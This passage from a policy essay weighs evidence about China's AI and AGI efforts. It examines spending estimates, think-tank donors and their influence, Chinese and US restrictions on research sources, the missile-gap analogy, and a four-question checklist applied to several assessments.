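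They asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude of their estimate, a few billion dollars and at most about 10 billion. That was enough to show that the Chinese government wasn't spending $70 billion on AI, a sum larger than the $63.3 billion it reported for civilian research and development of every kind in 2018. Jamieson wasn't necessarily wrong, since she may have included private spending, but the people who compared her figure with a Pentagon research budget were wrong to do so.

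Acharya and Arnold also showed why announcements by state-backed investment funds are a poor guide to spending. They found 48 funds that might invest in AI, with fundraising targets totalling $628 billion. The funds had probably raised no more than a third of that, and would invest it over several years in AI and many other technologies. Even on generous assumptions, this left between $2 billion and $8 billion for AI companies in 2018.

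A later CSET study, more worrying for Washington, estimated from more than 18,300 public contracts that China's military could be spending at least as much on AI as the American military, according to the South China Morning Post. Contracts are better evidence than an unexplained line in the accounts, so the 2019 figure for military research now deserves little weight.

### Who pays the assessors?

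CSET announced that it had more than $100 million in funding for 2019 to 2025 and that its main funder is Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy says it "incubated" the centre. Among the other donors listed in CSET's *Funding Policy*, Microsoft, Google Research and Scale AI each gave between $15,000 and $199,999, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000.

CNAS also publishes a list of its donors, grouped by the size of their gifts. In the year to September 2023, it received at least $500,000 each from Open Philanthropy, an Air Force office and the weapons maker Northrop Grumman. Google's charitable arm and CSET each gave between $250,000 and $499,999. CNAS offers corporate partners access to its experts and a chance to shape conversations about policy.

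Amazon, which rents out AI chips and so has a stake in the export rules, gave between $500,000 and $999,999 to Brookings in the year to June 2025. Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) also lists an anonymous donor of at least $2 million, and the list for the next six months (Brookings, 2026) includes two who each gave between $1 million and $2 million. Readers can't check whether an anonymous donor has business in China.

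RAND works largely under contract for US government agencies, including the armed forces. The Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington institute that warns about Chinese technology, depends much more on one person, Schmidt, who founded and funds it. Fortune (2020) pointed out that Schmidt, who was then urging Washington to spend more on AI, had invested in AI start-ups and owned a large stake in Alphabet. He has been fairly open about such interests. In the 2017 speech, he said he wanted Iran's best computer scientists in the United States, working for Google.

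A reader can't tell from a donor list whether money changed a conclusion, but can roughly test for it by checking whether the institute publishes findings that would disappoint its donors. CNAS published the view that AGI is "not the North Star" in Beijing, though Northrop Grumman, one of its donors, has little to gain from it. CSET concluded that one spending figure was too high and later published a more alarming one, with much the same funding throughout. These cases are decent evidence that donors don't dictate results.

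Donors have a clearer influence on which subjects get studied. Open Philanthropy funded CSET before the center had published anything, so the foundation helped decide that Washington would have dozens of people working on AI and security. Shared funding also makes agreement among think tanks weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy has funded CSET, CNAS and RAND, and CSET has funded CNAS, so a conclusion that all three reach has fewer than three independent confirmations.

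People who doubt the race claim have interests too. Nvidia would sell more chips if the US government stopped worrying about Chinese AI, and the Chinese government would face fewer restrictions. Concordia AI works in Beijing and could hardly publish evidence of a secret state programme if it found any. Analysts who rely on visas and interviews in China have a reason to be tactful. Open Philanthropy has funded both warnings about Chinese AI and, through the publication Transformer, criticism of such warnings.

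Some of the sceptics' arguments are also out of date. The new Five-Year Plan weakened part of Chan's case, and large investments in DeepSeek and Z.ai weakened the case made by ChinaTalk's Skeptic.

### What outsiders can and can't see

The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) database holds an estimated 90 percent or more of China's scholarly publications. In April 2023 it cut off foreign users' access to theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the census, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'*. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* reports that the official reason was a security review of personal and sensitive data. But the Wall Street Journal reported that findings by American think tanks, including CSET, had alarmed Beijing and helped prompt the restrictions.

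In Time magazine, researchers at the centre called the restrictions "a strategic mistake" for China. They had just lost a tool and would have objected anyway, but the loss is real. When CSET compiled its 850 papers on AGI-related research, its team couldn't read the full text of Chinese theses because its university library didn't subscribe to them. Judging by their titles, the theses may have been relevant more often than the journal articles.

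Military sources are also becoming scarcer. In February 2025, China's internet regulator restricted what people may publish online about the armed forces. War on the Rocks' *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* adds that the only authoritative Chinese textbook on military campaigns dates from 2006, and the best edition of the main work on strategy dates from 2013. Analysts studying how Chinese commanders would use advanced AI therefore have to start from books that predate it.

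Foreign analysts also have fewer chances to meet the people who build Chinese AI and check what they have read against what those people say in private. In 2026 Beijing began restricting foreign travel by top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September some executives' spouses and children also needed permission to travel abroad, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

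The capability of Chinese models has so far been the easiest thing to check, because anyone can download many of the best ones, but that could change. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* reports that in June 2026 the commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. An expert panel had already proposed that developers keep the most sensitive models unreleased or offer them only inside China. If Beijing imposed such limits, outside testers would have to rely much more on the developers' own scores.

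CSET acknowledges that publications may give an incomplete picture because countries don't usually share strategic work. This would lead analysts to underestimate China, but officials who write to please their superiors lead them to overestimate it. Triolo and Goodrich found that by early 2018 several large Chinese cities had issued AI plans that mostly echoed the national one, and that Beijing had announced an AI park that didn't seem to have major resources behind it. Earlier national campaigns for "big data" and "the internet of things" appeared to have petered out. A city plan that repeats the national plan's wording is weak evidence that local officials will build anything.

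The United States has also chosen to give up sources. On 1 October 2026 the Air Force eliminated all ten civilian posts at its China Aerospace Studies Institute, which translated Chinese military texts and published unclassified research. The Air Force says military staff will continue the work. The institute's director, Brendan Mulvaney, replied that civilians had always done all the research, according to Military Times' *Air Force, civilian staff dispute status of China Aerospace Studies Institute* (2026). The remaining posts are for two master sergeants and a deputy director, and the deputy director's post has been empty for over a year.

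Mulvaney attributes the decision to a quota for job cuts and the institute's lack of a role in training officers, not to the quality of its work. People downloaded more than 50,000 of its reports in 2025, according to War on the Rocks' *China is Watching Us. Is the U.S. Air Force Still Watching China?* (2026). Members of the House committee on China have since demanded an explanation from the Air Force (Scanlon, 2026, *Lawmakers press Air Force on civilian cuts at China aerospace institute*). The institute covered aircraft, missiles and space, so its loss barely affects estimates of Chinese chips or models, but it matters more for research on how China's armed forces would use them.

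### The missile gap

CSET warns that hiding research can lead a rival to make false assumptions, which can start a cycle of measures and countermeasures. Its "textbook example" is the missile gap. In the late 1950s, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting about his missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Kennedy had already sped up American missile production, and the Soviet Union later expanded its own force greatly.

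Secrecy was only part of the reason for the mistake. The Soviet government gained from appearing strong, and American politicians and air force officers who wanted more missiles also gained when the Soviets appeared strong. Similar incentives exist in AI, where Chinese companies want investors and American ones want contracts or lighter regulation.

CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) argues that Beijing's restrictions raise the risk of miscalculation. A scholar in the South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily* similarly says that foreigners "tend to assume the worst about China" when they lack information. CSET adds that governments will spy if they can't learn what they want from public sources, which leads to more research being kept secret.

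The comparison with Soviet missiles fits some claims better than others. Americans can download and test many Chinese models, which they couldn't do with the missiles, so an exaggerated claim about a new model rarely lasts more than a few weeks. Exaggerated claims about secret projects or the leadership's intentions could last much longer. People can also underestimate China's progress, as many Americans did before R1 surprised them.

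### A checklist

Four questions help to test any assessment of Chinese AGI:

1. Is the claim about what China intends, what it is doing or what it can do?
2. What is the original source, and is it evidence for that kind of claim?
3. Could someone else repeat the work and get the same answer?
4. What would show that the claim was wrong?

The $70 billion figure fails these checks because it was a claim about what China was doing, but its source was a speech and nobody outside the Air Force could repeat the calculation. Funding isn't on the list because a donor's interest doesn't answer any of these questions, though it is a reason to ask them more carefully.

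The table applies the questions to four assessments. The two about intention use public documents, but they would be the hardest to disprove because a government can have goals it hasn't written down.

| Assessment | Kind of claim | Source | Can others reproduce it? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson (Jamestown Foundation): AGI is a top priority for the Party's technology planners | Intention | National plans, Xi's remarks and local programmes | Partly. The texts are public, but Johnson decides which policies are "AGI-linked" | Budgets or instructions that treat AGI as one minor research topic among many |
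| CSET: China's work towards AGI is genuine | Effort | 850 scientific papers | Partly. Others can inspect the papers but can't repeat the experts' selection | The same search finding a similar mix of papers in countries with no interest in AGI |
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind | Capability | Tests in five fields | Mostly. The model is public, but some of the tests aren't | New private tests on which V4 Pro matches much more recent American models |
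| Chan (Brookings): policymakers want a general-purpose technology, not AGI | Intention | National plans, state support and company behaviour | Partly. The texts are public, but translators disagree about the key term | A binding national target for AGI, or a large state project to build it |
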